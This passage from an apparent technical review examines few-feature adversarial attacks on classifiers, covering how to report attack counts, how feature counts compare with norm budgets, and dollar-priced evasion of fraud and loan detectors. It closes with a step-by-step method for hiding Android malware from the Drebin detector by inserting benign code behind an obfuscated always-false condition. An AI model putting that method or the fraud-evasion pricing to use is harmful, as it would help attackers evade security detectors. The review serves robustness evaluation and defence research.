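The choice of attack can matter as much as the choice of network. The same comparison includes an attack from *GreedyPixel* (2025) that ranks the pixels once, on the unaltered image, and then sets them one at a time in that order. It reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 61.1 per cent with five pixels and 36.8 per cent with ten. Hardly any images can withstand five changed pixels, but a tester who used only this attack would conclude that most can.

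One reason is that the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of changing a whole pixel. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares the gain the gradient predicts from each additional pixel with the actual gain, partway through the newer attack. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.09).

### Text, network logs and patient records

Attacks on text often limit the share of words that may change. Lei and colleagues set the limit at 20 per cent, while Bao and colleagues allowed six words whatever the length of the text. The six-word limit is looser for a 20-word message, where 20 per cent is four words, but stricter for a 200-word review, where 20 per cent is 40 words.

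For text and logs, the number of changed features also depends on how the features are encoded. Bao and colleagues treat each position in a text or log as one categorical feature, which takes one value from an unordered list, so replacing "good" with "fine" changes one feature. But a classifier may represent the same position as a row of yes/no entries, one for each word in the list. The replacement then switches one entry off and another on, so the Hamming distance is two.

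Attacks on network logs and patient records can require as few changed features as attacks on images. On ordinary networks, the full search by Wang and colleagues never needed more than one change, but the same kind of search by Bao and colleagues failed on a fifth of the network intrusions when allowed five changes. The two experiments must have differed in classifier, inputs or goal, because otherwise five changes would always have been enough.

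The attackers in all of these experiments could use the classifier's gradients. The results date from 2019 to 2023, so they describe older classifiers.

### Why a mean over successes misleads

Suppose a tester attacks a detector with ten malicious inputs and may change up to 20 features in each. Eight inputs evade it, with greedy counts of 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9. The other two are still detected after 20 changes. The mean over the eight successful attacks is 32/8 = 4.0.

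The owner now hardens the detector. The four easiest inputs each need one more change than before, which gives counts of 2, 3, 3 and 4. The other six inputs no longer evade the detector within 20 changes. No input has become easier, but the mean count over the successful evasions has fallen to 12 / 4 = 3.0.

| | Original detector | Hardened detector |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that evade it within 20 changes | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
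| Mean over successful attacks | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean with each failure entered as 20 | 7.2 | 13.2 |
| Median with each failure placed above 20 | 4.5 | above 20 |

The mean falls because the higher counts drop out of the average when the detector is hardened. Counting each failure as 20 changes puts the detectors in the right order, but the mean then depends on the budget. If the budget had been 100 changes and the same two inputs had still failed, the original detector's mean would have been 23.2 instead of 7.2.

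The median doesn't have this problem as long as more than half of the attacks succeed. The tester only has to know that the failures lie above the budget. If half or more of the attacks fail, she can't give an exact median, but "above 20" is still a correct and useful answer.

Heshmati and colleagues compared their attack with others on image networks. Their attack changed the fewest pixels, except in some cases where another attack had failed on some of the images. The other attack's lower count in those cases is not evidence of a better search, because the images it failed on may have been the ones that needed the most changes.

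### What to report with a count

The whole security evaluation curve holds more information than any average. For the ten inputs above, the number still detected at each budget is:

| Feature budget | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hardened detector | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

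The hardened detector is at least as good at every budget, and the curve also shows the median and the share of attacks that fail. When there's no room for a curve, the median and the success rate at a few budgets give nearly as much information. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) reports both for an attack that minimizes the number of changed values, and treats the count for a failed attack as infinite.

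A reader also needs to know how a paper treats inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) ignores them and counts an attack as successful only if the network had classified the image correctly. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) also leaves them out, and notes that two networks may then be tested on different sets of images. Cinà and colleagues instead include these images and count them as needing zero changes.

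Entering a zero for each image the model already misclassifies can greatly lower the median number of changed features. In the one-pixel experiments, AlexNet classified only 57 per cent of its images correctly. If the other 43 per cent were entered as zeros, an attack would have to flip only another 8 per cent of the images with one pixel to bring the median down to one.

Accuracy after an attack has a similar problem, because it mixes the damage from the attack with the mistakes that the network makes anyway. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) gives results for networks trained to resist few-pixel attacks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With ten changed pixels, their accuracy was between 41.6 and 55.3 per cent. The network with 55.3 per cent misclassified nearly half of the images under attack, but its accuracy without any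 attack was only 63.8 per cent, so the attack flipped 13 per cent of the images that it had classified correctly. The network with 41.6 per cent started at 67.0 per cent, so the attack flipped 38 per cent of the images that it had classified correctly.

Percentages are useful beside a count but can't replace it, because the two can rank cases in opposite orders. *GreedyPixel* sets its limits at 10 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet, which are 1 and 0.1 per cent of the image. The ImageNet attacker can therefore change five times as many pixels, but only a tenth as large a share of the image. In the figures from 2026, fooling the ordinary ImageNet network also takes more changed pixels than fooling the CIFAR-10 one, but a much smaller share of the image.

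A percentage is also hard to interpret unless the total is stated. Adding 3.5 features to an Android app changes about 0.0006 per cent of the 545,333 features in the Drebin data. But the average malware app has only 62 of those features, so the same additions lengthen its feature list by about 6 per cent. For colour images, the total may be the number of pixels or the number of colour values. Cinà and colleagues use the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, while the total for the one-pixel attack is the image's 1,024 pixels.

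### Why a few changes can be enough

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that low counts follow from the geometry of the classifiers. In their account, an attacker can fool a network that distinguishes $m$ classes by changing about $m$ input values, however many values the input has. The argument is about targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses which wrong class the network outputs.

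The argument begins with a simpler classifier that draws 20 flat boundaries through the input space. Each boundary has two sides, so there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations of sides, and each combination is a region with its own label. Moving a single input value in one direction pushes the input towards a particular side of each boundary. If those sides define the target region, the attacker only has to move the value far enough. But any one value is unlikely to push in the right direction for all 20 boundaries, so the input would need about a million values to choose from for this to work reliably.

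Changing two values gives the attacker far more options than changing one, because she can also vary how much she changes each. Each pair can reach 40 combinations of sides. An input with 250 values has 31,125 pairs, which could reach about 1.2 million combinations if they never overlapped. Because they do overlap, the pairs in an experiment with 250 values reached about 35 per cent of the combinations. The share rises quickly towards 100 per cent as inputs get larger. Shamir and colleagues couldn't prove the result for pairs, so it rests partly on these experiments.

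A ReLU network is more complicated, but it is linear within each of a large number of regions. Inside one region, changing an input value by a given amount always has the same effect on the outputs. Take a network with two outputs and two pixels that the attacker may change:

| | Effect on output 1 | Effect on output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise pixel A by 1 | +2 | −1 |
| Raise pixel B by 1 | +1 | +1 |

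To lower output 1 by 3 and raise output 2 by 3, she solves $2a + b = -3$ and $-a + b = 3$, which gives $a = -2$ and $b = 1$. In general, $m$ pixels are enough to move $m$ outputs in any direction, unless the effects of some pixels duplicate each other.

The attack on a whole network joins many such steps together:

1. Pick any input that the network assigns to the target class, and draw a straight line to it from the original input.
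2. Record the network's outputs along that line. They form a path from the original outputs to the target's outputs.
3. Choose $m$ pixels and leave all the others as they are.
4. Solve the equations for the current region, and move the chosen pixels so that the outputs follow the path.
5. At the edge of the region, work out the new effects and solve the equations again. Continue until the outputs match the target's.

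The attacker may cross thousands of regions, but she always changes the same $m$ pixels, so the feature count never exceeds $m$. In L1 or L2, by contrast, a long series of small changes can add up to a large distance.

The search can get stuck at an edge if the effects on the far side push it back. Changing one extra pixel gives the attacker a choice of directions, which lets her get past such edges. The steps can also become shorter and shorter without ever reaching the target, and Shamir and colleagues don't prove that an extra pixel always prevents this.

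In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on the MNIST digits and chose the 11 pixels that varied most between training images. By changing only those pixels, they could make the network classify a 7 as any of the other nine digits, with the same outputs as a real example of that digit. Many of the randomized runs failed, but enough succeeded to reach every digit. The attack didn't work with ten pixels.

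The argument assumes that every input value can be any real number. The small example above wouldn't work on an image, because pixel A has to go down by 2 and brightness runs only from 0 to 1. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their analysis doesn't apply directly to images. It doesn't apply to yes/no features either, since those can't change in small steps.

Results from attacks that keep pixels within their range suggest that this assumption matters a great deal. JSMA changed about 32 pixels on average to turn one MNIST digit into another, although it is a greedy attack and may have changed more than necessary. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, so by the same argument about 11 colour values should be enough, which is as few as four pixels. Yet one of the networks trained against few-pixel attacks was still 58 per cent accurate when the attacker could change 20 pixels,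 or 60 colour values. Better attacks might lower that figure, but the limited range probably explains much of the difference from the prediction. Shamir and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make up for a limited range by changing more pixels by smaller amounts, but they don't say how many more.

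## How does a feature count compare with a norm budget?

A norm budget limits the size of the whole change, while a feature budget limits how many features the attacker can change. With yes/no features, an L1 or L2 budget permits the same changes as some feature budget. With numerical features, no fixed rule converts one kind of budget into the other. Two classifiers can withstand nearly the same L-infinity change even though evading one requires changing 50 features and evading the other requires changing one.

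### The smallest change that flips a linear classifier

The comparison is easy for linear classifiers, because a simple rule gives the smallest change in each measure. Let $m$ be the margin, the amount the score must fall to reach zero. If the attacker moves feature $i$ by a distance $d_i$ in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by $|w_i|\,d_i$. These falls must add up to slightly more than $m$, and the smallest change that achieves this depends on the measure.

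- Under L-infinity she pays only for the largest single change, so she moves every feature by the same distance. The score then falls by that distance times the sum of the absolute weights.
- Under L1 she pays for each unit of movement, so she spends it all on the feature with the largest weight.
- Under L2 she pays for the squares of the changes, which makes one big change expensive. Her best choice is to move each feature in proportion to its weight, by $m|w_i| / \sum_j w_j^2$.
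- Under the feature count the size of a change costs nothing, so she moves each feature as far as it will go, starting with the largest gain.

The first three give these distances to the point where the score reaches zero:

$$\text{L-infinity: } \frac{m}{\sum_i |w_i|} \qquad \text{L2: } \frac{m}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}} \qquad \text{L1: } \frac{m}{\max_i |w_i|}$$

As before, the minimum feature count is the smallest $k$ for which the $k$ largest gains add up to more than $m$, where the gain from feature $i$ is $|w_i|$ times the furthest that feature can move.

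*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of the three formulas. The smallest change that flips the classifier's decision, measured in the $L_p$ norm, is $m$ divided by the $L_q$ norm of the weights, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The formula therefore uses the L1 norm of the weights when the change is measured in L-infinity, the L-infinity norm when it is measured in L1, and the L2 norm when it is measured in L2. The feature count has no formula of this kind. Doubling the margin doubles all three distances but may leave the count unchanged.

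### Two classifiers with 784 features

Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each of which can move by 1 in the direction that helps the attacker, and the margin is 0.495. One classifier gives every pixel a weight of 0.01. A second classifier gives one pixel a weight of 1 and the other 783 a weight of 0.01.

| Smallest flipping change | All weights 0.01 | One weight 1, the rest 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
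| L-infinity | 0.063 | 0.056 | 1.1 |
| L2 | 1.77 | 0.48 | 3.7 |
| L1 | 49.5 | 0.495 | 100 |
| Feature count | 50 | 1 | 50 |

On a scale of 255 brightness levels, the L-infinity distances are about 16 and 14, so a tester who used only that norm would call the classifiers about equally robust. The heavy pixel hardly affects these distances because the 783 light pixels have a combined weight of 7.83. An attacker who may change only a few pixels can't use that combined weight, so her success depends on the heavy pixel.

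The measures can also rank classifiers in opposite orders. If the light weights in the second classifier drop from 0.01 to 0.005, its L-infinity distance rises to 0.101, above the first classifier's 0.063, but changing one pixel is still enough to evade it.

The formulas assume that each feature can move as far as the attack requires. In the first classifier, no single pixel can move by 49.5, but all the weights are equal, so the attacker can spread the change over 50 pixels without increasing the L1 distance. If one pixel had a weight of 0.02, the L1 formula would give 24.75. But that pixel can only move by 1, so the attacker has to get the rest of the fall in the score from pixels with weights of 0.01, and the true L1 distance is 48.5.

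Some conversions hold for any classifier, linear or not, if no feature can change by more than 1. Changing $k$ features then produces an L1 distance of at most $k$ and an L2 distance of at most $\sqrt{k}$. The minimum feature count is therefore at least the smallest L1 distance that flips the classification, and at least the square of the smallest L2 distance that does so. For the first classifier, the L1 distance of 49.5 implies a count of at least 50, which is the actual minimum, while the L2 distance implies only a count of at least four. An L-infinity distance below 1 cannot rule out a count of one, since changing a single feature by its full range may be enough.

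### Yes/no features

When features are yes/no, the L1 norm of a modification equals the number of changed features, and the L2 norm is the square root of that number. A feature budget of 20, an L1 budget of 20 and an L2 budget of √20 (about 4.47) therefore permit the same changes. An L-infinity budget cannot limit how many features change, because it permits no changes below 1 and any number of changes at 1.

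The three distance formulas don't apply to yes/no features because they allow fractional changes. If the first classifier's features were yes/no, the L2 formula would still give 1.77, which requires moving every feature by 0.063. The smallest attack possible with yes/no features changes 50 of them and has an L2 length of 7.07.

The choice of measure therefore matters mainly for numerical features, such as pixel brightness, sensor readings or the keyword tallies of a PDF detector.

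### Pixels and colour values

On colour images, the best attack depends on whether the attacker counts pixels or colour values. Suppose she needs a total gain of more than 1.2 against a linear classifier. One pixel offers a gain of 0.5 from each of its three colours, and another offers 0.9 from red and nothing from the other two. If she counts pixels, she changes all three colours of the first pixel and leaves the second alone. If she counts colour values, she needs to change only two, the red of the second pixel and any one colour of the first.

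Heshmati and colleagues report both counts for four attacks on a small CIFAR-10 network. Each attack made the network misclassify every image, and any wrong answer counted as a success.

| Attack | Pixels changed | Colour values changed |
|---|---|---|
| ATOS, set to minimize colour values | 10 | 14 |
| ATOS, set to minimize pixels | 6 | 18 |
| An earlier attack that selects whole pixels | 7 | 21 |
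| An earlier attack that selects single colour values | 15 | 21 |

Each version of ATOS scores best on the measure it minimizes but worse than the other version on the other measure. The two earlier attacks change the same number of colour values, although one changes more than twice as many pixels as the other. On an ImageNet vision transformer (a network that processes an image in patches), the earlier whole-pixel attack changed fewer pixels than the first version of ATOS (170 against 283) but more colour values (509 against 371).

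Heshmati and colleagues argue for counting pixels, because a viewer sees an altered pixel however many of its colour values have changed. That makes sense if the aim is to keep the change from being noticed. Colour values are the better unit for comparing a count with an L1 or L2 budget, because those norms are also computed over colour values.

### The size of each change

A pixel that moves by one brightness level adds as much to a feature count as one that goes from black to white. An attacker limited only by a feature budget will therefore usually make large changes. If she must also keep each change small, she needs to make many more. Heshmati and colleagues ran three attacks on two networks, first with no limit on the size of a change and then with the largest change held to an average of about 8 levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet. The table gives the number of changed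 pixels.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, any size | CIFAR-10, about 8 levels | ImageNet, any size | ImageNet, about 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOS | 6 | 48 | 98 | 739 |
| Earlier whole-pixel attack | 7 | 113 | 393 | 1,497 |
| Earlier colour-value attack | 15 | 76 | 503 | 851 |

ATOS needed about eight times as many pixels once it had to keep the changes small. The order of the two earlier attacks also reversed on both networks. (The whole-pixel attack failed on 4.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images under the limit, and ATOS discourages large changes instead of forbidding them, so its largest change varied more from image to image.)

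Large changes also make the gradient less reliable. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the error in the gradient's prediction by half the squared length of the change, times a number that describes how quickly the gradient varies. The squared length can be as high as 3 for a full change to one colour pixel, but is at most 0.25 for a change within an L2 budget of 0.5, a common choice for CIFAR-10. With the same rate of variation, the error could be twelve times as large for the single pixel. This is one reason methods that work well under an L2 or L-infinity budget can do badly under a feature budget.

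### When only some features are open to the attacker

Sometimes the attacker has a norm budget but can reach only part of the input, such as one of several sensors. Godfrey and colleagues studied how the two limits combine. If $d$ of the $n$ features are open to her and her budget in the norm $L_p$ is $\varepsilon$, they found that her success rate depends almost entirely on one number:

$$\varepsilon \left(\frac{d}{n}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

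For a linear classifier, limiting which features the attacker can change raises the budget she needs more under L-infinity than under L2. Under L-infinity, the smallest change that flips the decision is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights on the features she can change. If she can change only a random tenth of the features, that sum shrinks to about a tenth, so she needs about ten times the budget. Under L2, the margin is divided by the square root of the sum of squared weights, which shrinks to about a third, so she needs about 3.2 times the budget.

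Godfrey and colleagues tested this on neural networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image they drew a random set of colour values, let a gradient attack change only those, and recorded whether the network misclassified the result. They repeated this with many budgets and set sizes, using eight of each on 10,000 ImageNet images. The curves of attack success against budget varied greatly with set size, but they nearly coincided once the budgets were rescaled by the formula.

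They also note that success dropped considerably only when fewer than about 10 per cent of the values were open. That figure must depend on the budgets they tried, because nothing in the formula changes at 10 per cent. Losing half the features will hinder an attacker with a small budget, while one with a very large budget may do just as well without 95 per cent of them.

The formula works less well for L1, where $1/q$ is zero and it predicts that closing off features makes no difference. But in the second example classifier, if 78 of the 784 pixels are chosen at random and left open, the heavy pixel is among them only about one time in ten. Otherwise, the L1 distance jumps from 0.495 to 49.5. Godfrey and colleagues explain the poor fit similarly, noting that the largest weight in a small random set is usually smaller than the largest weight overall. They also suspect that their L1 attack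 was searching badly, because its success sometimes fell as the budget grew.

These results apply to features picked at random, but an attacker with a feature budget picks her own, which can do far more damage. In the experiments from 2026, changing 50 well-chosen pixels, 0.1 per cent of the image, reduced an ordinary ImageNet network to 3.3 per cent accuracy. Taken at face value, the formula implies that changing a random 0.1 per cent of an image's colour values by their full range does no more damage than changing all of them by 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level. The number of features an attacker can change is therefore a poor guide to her chances of success unless it is clear who chooses them.

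### How many pixels an L1 budget buys

Researchers often use the L1 norm as a stand-in for the feature count because L1 attacks tend to put most of the change into a few features. But an L1 budget also allows small changes to many features. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with an L1 budget of 4 could move four colour values across their whole range or 510 values by 2 levels each.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* tests whether attacks depend on large changes to individual colour values. It runs three L1 attacks on ordinary image networks, with a budget of 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet, and caps how far any one colour value can move. The six caps range from 64 levels out of 255 down to 2. For each of 18 combinations of attack, network and data set, the paper looks for the tightest cap that keeps at least 95 per cent of the attack's original success rate.

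In all 18, that cap was 32 levels or lower. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97 per cent of their success, and the largest change to any value fell by a median of 80 per cent. The effective support nearly tripled. This is a softer version of the feature count:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |\delta_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to value $i$. If 50 values change by equal amounts, the effective support is 50. If some change much more than others, it is lower, so it never exceeds the number of changed values.

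A capped attack might look more spread out only because it used less of its budget. To check, the authors reran the uncapped attack on the same images with the same L1 size that the capped attack had used. On an ImageNet network, the median effective support was still 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it. The attack also has to search within the cap from the start. When they ran an uncapped attack on CIFAR-10 and cut its changes down to 16 levels afterwards, its success rate was 47 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for a search that stayed within the cap throughout.

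The 97 per cent figure may make the capped attacks look slightly better than they are, because the uncapped attacks sometimes searched poorly. On an ImageNet vision transformer, one attack succeeded on 63.5 per cent of the images without a cap and on 78.75 per cent with a cap of 32 levels. A cap only removes options, so the uncapped attack must have missed changes that were available to it.

Ordinary image networks seem to behave more like the example classifier with equal weights, where spreading the change over more pixels does not increase the L1 distance. In the example classifier with one heavy pixel, capping each pixel's change at 32 levels would raise the L1 distance from 0.495 to about 37.

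Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, varied the norm itself. They attacked nine kinds of network on four image collections under norms between L1 and L2, such as $L_{1.3}$, whose size is

$$\left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^{1.3}\right)^{1/1.3}.$$

The budget for each norm was set so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level, which made the attacks about equally damaging.

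Duhme and colleagues argue that a strict count is too crude for this comparison because it includes changes too small to see. The second example classifier supports this. Its smallest flipping change in $L_{1.3}$ moves the heavy pixel by almost 0.5 and each of the others by about a ten-millionth, so a strict count gives 784 although practically all of the change is in one pixel. They instead used two measures of concentration. One, the Hoyer measure, depends only on the effective support and the size of the image, and runs from 0 when all pixels change equally to 1 when only one changes.

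The changes were most concentrated at around $L_{1.3}$, not at L1 as one might expect. The search method partly explains this, so the result doesn't show that L1 is inherently worse at finding small sets of pixels. The L1 attack used a different algorithm from all the others, and on most networks it changed more pixels than the attack at $L_{1.01}$, which is almost the same norm. Duhme and colleagues recommend norms between $L_{1.3}$ and $L_{1.5}$ to attackers who want changes that are both concentrated and smooth, with the higher values suiting transformers.

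### Does training against one norm protect against the others?

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked inputs, typically under a single norm budget. A linear classifier resists L-infinity attacks if the sum of its absolute weights is small, which is possible even if one weight is large. Training that only reduces this sum may therefore do little against an attacker who changes one feature.

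L-infinity and L2 budgets can each permit changes that the other forbids. With 784 features, an L-infinity budget of 0.1 permits changes with an L2 length of up to 2.8, which would exceed an L2 budget of 1. That L2 budget permits a change of 1 to a single feature, which is ten times the L-infinity limit. *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019) uses the geometry of the two sets of permitted changes to argue that training against one type of attack does not guarantee protection against the other. Its theoretical argument assumes that successful attacks are spread evenly through the input space, which may not be true of real attacks.

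*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that robustness to one kind of change doesn't always carry over to others and sometimes makes a network worse at resisting them. It also reports that testing at a single budget can be misleading. In *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020), networks trained on a modified L2 attack resisted L-infinity attacks much better than networks trained on the standard L2 attack.

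More recent results show a similar mixture. In the experiments with capped L1 attacks, an L1 attack that fooled two ordinary ImageNet networks on 89 and 64 per cent of images fooled a network trained against L-infinity attacks on only 21 per cent. The networks have different designs, so training may not explain the whole difference, but it probably helped. The trained network was still vulnerable to large changes. Every cap tested, even 64 levels, reduced the attack's success against it by more than 5 per cent, as one would expect if the training had taught the network to resist small changes to each value and little else.

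Few-pixel attacks show the gap most clearly. With 20 changed pixels, the nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist small changes to the whole image were far less accurate than the two trained against few-pixel attacks. Whole-image training did help, since changing ten pixels was enough to defeat an ordinary network on nearly every image, but the protection was far too weak to rely on.

Duhme and colleagues are more optimistic, inferring that adversarial training is particularly effective against attacks that change few pixels. They trained networks on attacks under norms chosen at random between L1 and L2, and found that attacks near L1 then had to change almost the whole image. But their attacks didn't minimize the number of pixels changed, so changing a few well-chosen ones might still have been enough. The nine CIFAR-10 networks are a reason for doubt, although they were trained differently.

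Some defences train against several norms at once, and their designers report union accuracy, the share of inputs the network still classifies correctly under all the attacks tested. *S2O* (2026) notes that this can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single norm. Union accuracy is often low. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports 18.2 per cent on CIFAR-100 for L1, L2 and L-infinity together, up from 15.9 per cent for the better of two earlier methods. Training against more kinds of attack makes conflicts more likely. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from a network trained against L-infinity attacks, measured how training against each of 21 attacks affected robustness to the others, and found that the total losses slightly outweighed the total gains.

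Even a good union accuracy is little evidence of robustness to few-pixel attacks, because the usual budgets hardly allow them. *S2O* uses an L1 budget of 12, L2 budgets of 0.5 and 1.5, and L-infinity budgets of 2 and 8 levels. An L1 budget of 12 is enough to change four colour pixels completely. An L2 budget of 1.5 is enough to change two colour values completely, which is less than one pixel. The L2 budget of 0.5 and both L-infinity budgets are too small to change even one value completely. Changing 20 pixels completely would take an L1 budget of 60 or an L2 budget of 7.7.

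Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, note that the available benchmarks don't cover attacks that change few features, although a network that resists small changes to every feature may be much weaker against such attacks. They also found that rankings within a single norm depend on the budget. When they moved away from the standard L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking. They therefore plot accuracy against budget separately for the feature count, L1, L2 and L-infinity. They score each defence by how far its curve falls below the best accuracy that any tested defence achieves at each budget.

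## When does the number of changed features reflect the attacker's real cost?

A feature count measures an attack's cost well if every change costs about the same, the size of a change doesn't matter, and each change leaves the other features alone. These conditions roughly hold for a spammer who edits words. They fail for a fraudster who can switch devices for ten cents but needs $20 for a new payment card, and for a malware author who adds dozens of features whenever she copies in a block of code. A count also omits the work of finding which features to change.

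### Giving each feature a price

Suppose that changing feature $i$ costs $c_i$. An attack that changes the set of features $S$ then costs

$$C(S) = \sum_{i \in S} c_i.$$

The feature count is the special case in which every price is 1. For numerical features, the price can apply to each unit of movement, which gives a weighted version of the L1 distance:

$$C(x', x) = \sum_i c_i\,|x'_i - x_i|.$$

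Lowd and Meek defined the minimal adversarial cost of a classifier as the lowest cost of any input that it lets through. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, use the same definition with weighted L1 costs. They suggest a high weight for removing the web address that a spam message is meant to advertise. In their longer paper, Nelson and colleagues also allow a weight of zero for features the attacker doesn't care about and an infinite weight for features she must keep. The rules on permitted changes in the earlier linear example are equivalent to weights of 1 or infinity.

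With unequal prices, the cheapest attack may change more features than necessary. Suppose a linear fraud detector gives a payment a score of 3.0 and blocks payments that score zero or above. The fraudster can make three changes, with these invented gains and prices:

| Change | Gain | Price | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payment card | 3.2 | $10 | 0.32 |
| New email address | 2.0 | $2 | 1.0 |
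| Different device | 1.5 | $1 | 1.5 |

A new card is enough on its own, so the attack that changes the fewest features changes one and costs $10. Changing the email address and the device also works, because together these changes lower the score by 3.5. That attack changes two features but costs $3.

A greedy attacker who ranks changes by gain per dollar finds the $3 attack, but this ranking can also miss the cheapest attack. For a second payment with a score of 1.8, the attacker changes the device first, which lowers the score to 0.3, and then has to change the email address too, for a total of $3. Changing only the email address would have been enough and would have cost $2.

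The ranking fails because the attacker can't buy part of a change. If she could, her cheapest attack would be to change the device and slightly more than 15 per cent of the email address, for about $1.30. When she can only buy whole changes, finding the cheapest set is a form of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the best items under a limit on their total weight. It is NP-hard in general but easy to solve when the prices are small whole numbers.

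### When the size of a change matters

When numerical features have no limits, the minimum number of changed features on a linear classifier is always one. Nelson and colleagues extend this result to any classifier whose detected inputs form a convex set. For every successful attack, there is another with the same weighted L1 cost that changes only one feature.

For example, suppose changing the first feature costs $1 per unit and changing the second costs $2 per unit, and an attack succeeds by moving the first by 3 and the second by 1, for a total of $5. The same $5 could instead move the first feature alone by 5 or the second alone by 2.5. The original attack lies on the straight line between these two points. If the classifier detected both points, it would also detect the original attack, because the detected set is convex. At least one of the single-feature attacks must therefore succeed.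 The minimum number of changed features is one, regardless of what the cheapest attack costs.

Limits on the features give the count some meaning, but one change can still be much harder to make than another. A loan applicant changes one feature whether she overstates her income by $50 or by $50,000. Direction can also matter, since making an online account look older may be harder than making it look newer.

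### Prices for payments and loans

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, put dollar prices on attacks against classifiers that read tables of data, in which each column has its own meaning. They argue that the number of changes is a poor constraint for such data because the features differ so much. These are some of their prices:

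| Data | Change | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | different device | $0.10 |
| Card payments | different email domain | $0.20 |
| Card payments | different type of payment card | about $20 |
| Home loans | email address, or day or hour of application | $0.10 |
| Home loans | income | $1 for each extra $1 |
| Home loans | phone number | $10 |
| Home loans | official documents, such as car ownership | $100 |

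The prices for payment cards and phone numbers come from darknet marketplaces, and the other prices are estimates based on hypothetical scenarios. On the payment data, two changes can cost 30 cents while one change costs $20.

In each round, their greedy attack runs the classifier on every available change and picks the one with the largest gain per dollar. They tried it on logistic regression (a linear classifier), boosted trees and a neural network called TabNet. With a limit of $10, which is too little for a new card, the attack succeeded on an average of 45 per cent of the payments that the classifiers had judged correctly. With $30 it succeeded on 57 per cent.

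Kireev and colleagues also computed the lowest possible cost by searching the attacks from cheapest to most expensive. The greedy attack usually found this minimum. Its median cost equaled the minimum and its mean was 1.80 times the minimum, but a few attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum.

A single bad purchase could explain such an outlier. A fraudster who buys a $20 card when a ten-cent change of device would have worked pays 200 times the minimum, but she still changes only one feature, the smallest possible count. Only three features of a payment could be changed, so no attack on these data could change more than three times the minimum number. A greedy attack can therefore be nearly optimal by count and still waste nearly all of the attacker's money.

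### Attacks that are worth different amounts

A feature budget usually gives the attacker the same number of changes for every input. But a fraudster will spend more to get a $2,000 payment through than a $200 one. Kireev and colleagues write the profit from an attack as

$$u = g - c,$$

where $g$ is what the attacker gains if the altered input gets through and $c$ is what the changes cost. If she wants a profit of at least $\tau$, she can spend up to $g - \tau$. With a required profit of $50, she could spend $150 on a $200 payment but only $10 on a $60 payment, which rules out a new card.

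In the payment experiments, the average profit from a successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the classifier. In the loan experiments, it ranged from $400,000 to $600,000, because the whole loan counted as the attacker's gain.

How well a defence rates also depends on how much each input is worth to the attacker. When Kireev and colleagues hardened classifiers against attackers with the same spending limit for every loan application, some of the hardened classifiers let profit-seeking attackers make more money than before. This can happen because a defence that stops most attacks may still let through the most profitable ones. A security evaluation curve wouldn't show the problem, because it gives small and large loans the same weight.

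### One edit can change many features

Adding the prices of individual changes gives the attacker's total cost only if the attacker can buy each change separately. Someone who buys an old social media account may get its age, followers and past activity in one purchase. Kireev and colleagues mostly avoid such cases by choosing features they could treat as independent.

Malware authors can't avoid them, because they have to produce a working file. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the unplanned changes side-effect features. If $\delta$ is the change the attacker wants and $\eta$ is the vector of side effects, the classifier reads

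$$x' = x + \delta + \eta.$$

To add a call to a function, an attacker may also have to supply valid parameters and import the code the function depends on. Each addition may switch on another feature. These side effects can help or hurt the attacker, and she often can't calculate them in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues designed an attack on the Drebin malware detector that takes side effects into account:

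1. Pick the 500 features that most strongly suggest to Drebin that an app is harmless.
2. For each one, find up to five pieces of code in real harmless apps that contain the feature, and cut them out with everything they need to run.
3. Insert each piece into a nearly empty app to see which features it adds, and discard it if its overall effect is to look malicious.
4. Rank the remaining pieces by how far each would lower the malware's score, counting only features that the malware lacks.
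5. Select pieces in that order until the malware would pass, skipping any that add more than one permission or a permission that Android classes as dangerous.
6. Insert the selected code behind a condition that is always false, written so that automatic tools can't easily tell that the code never runs.

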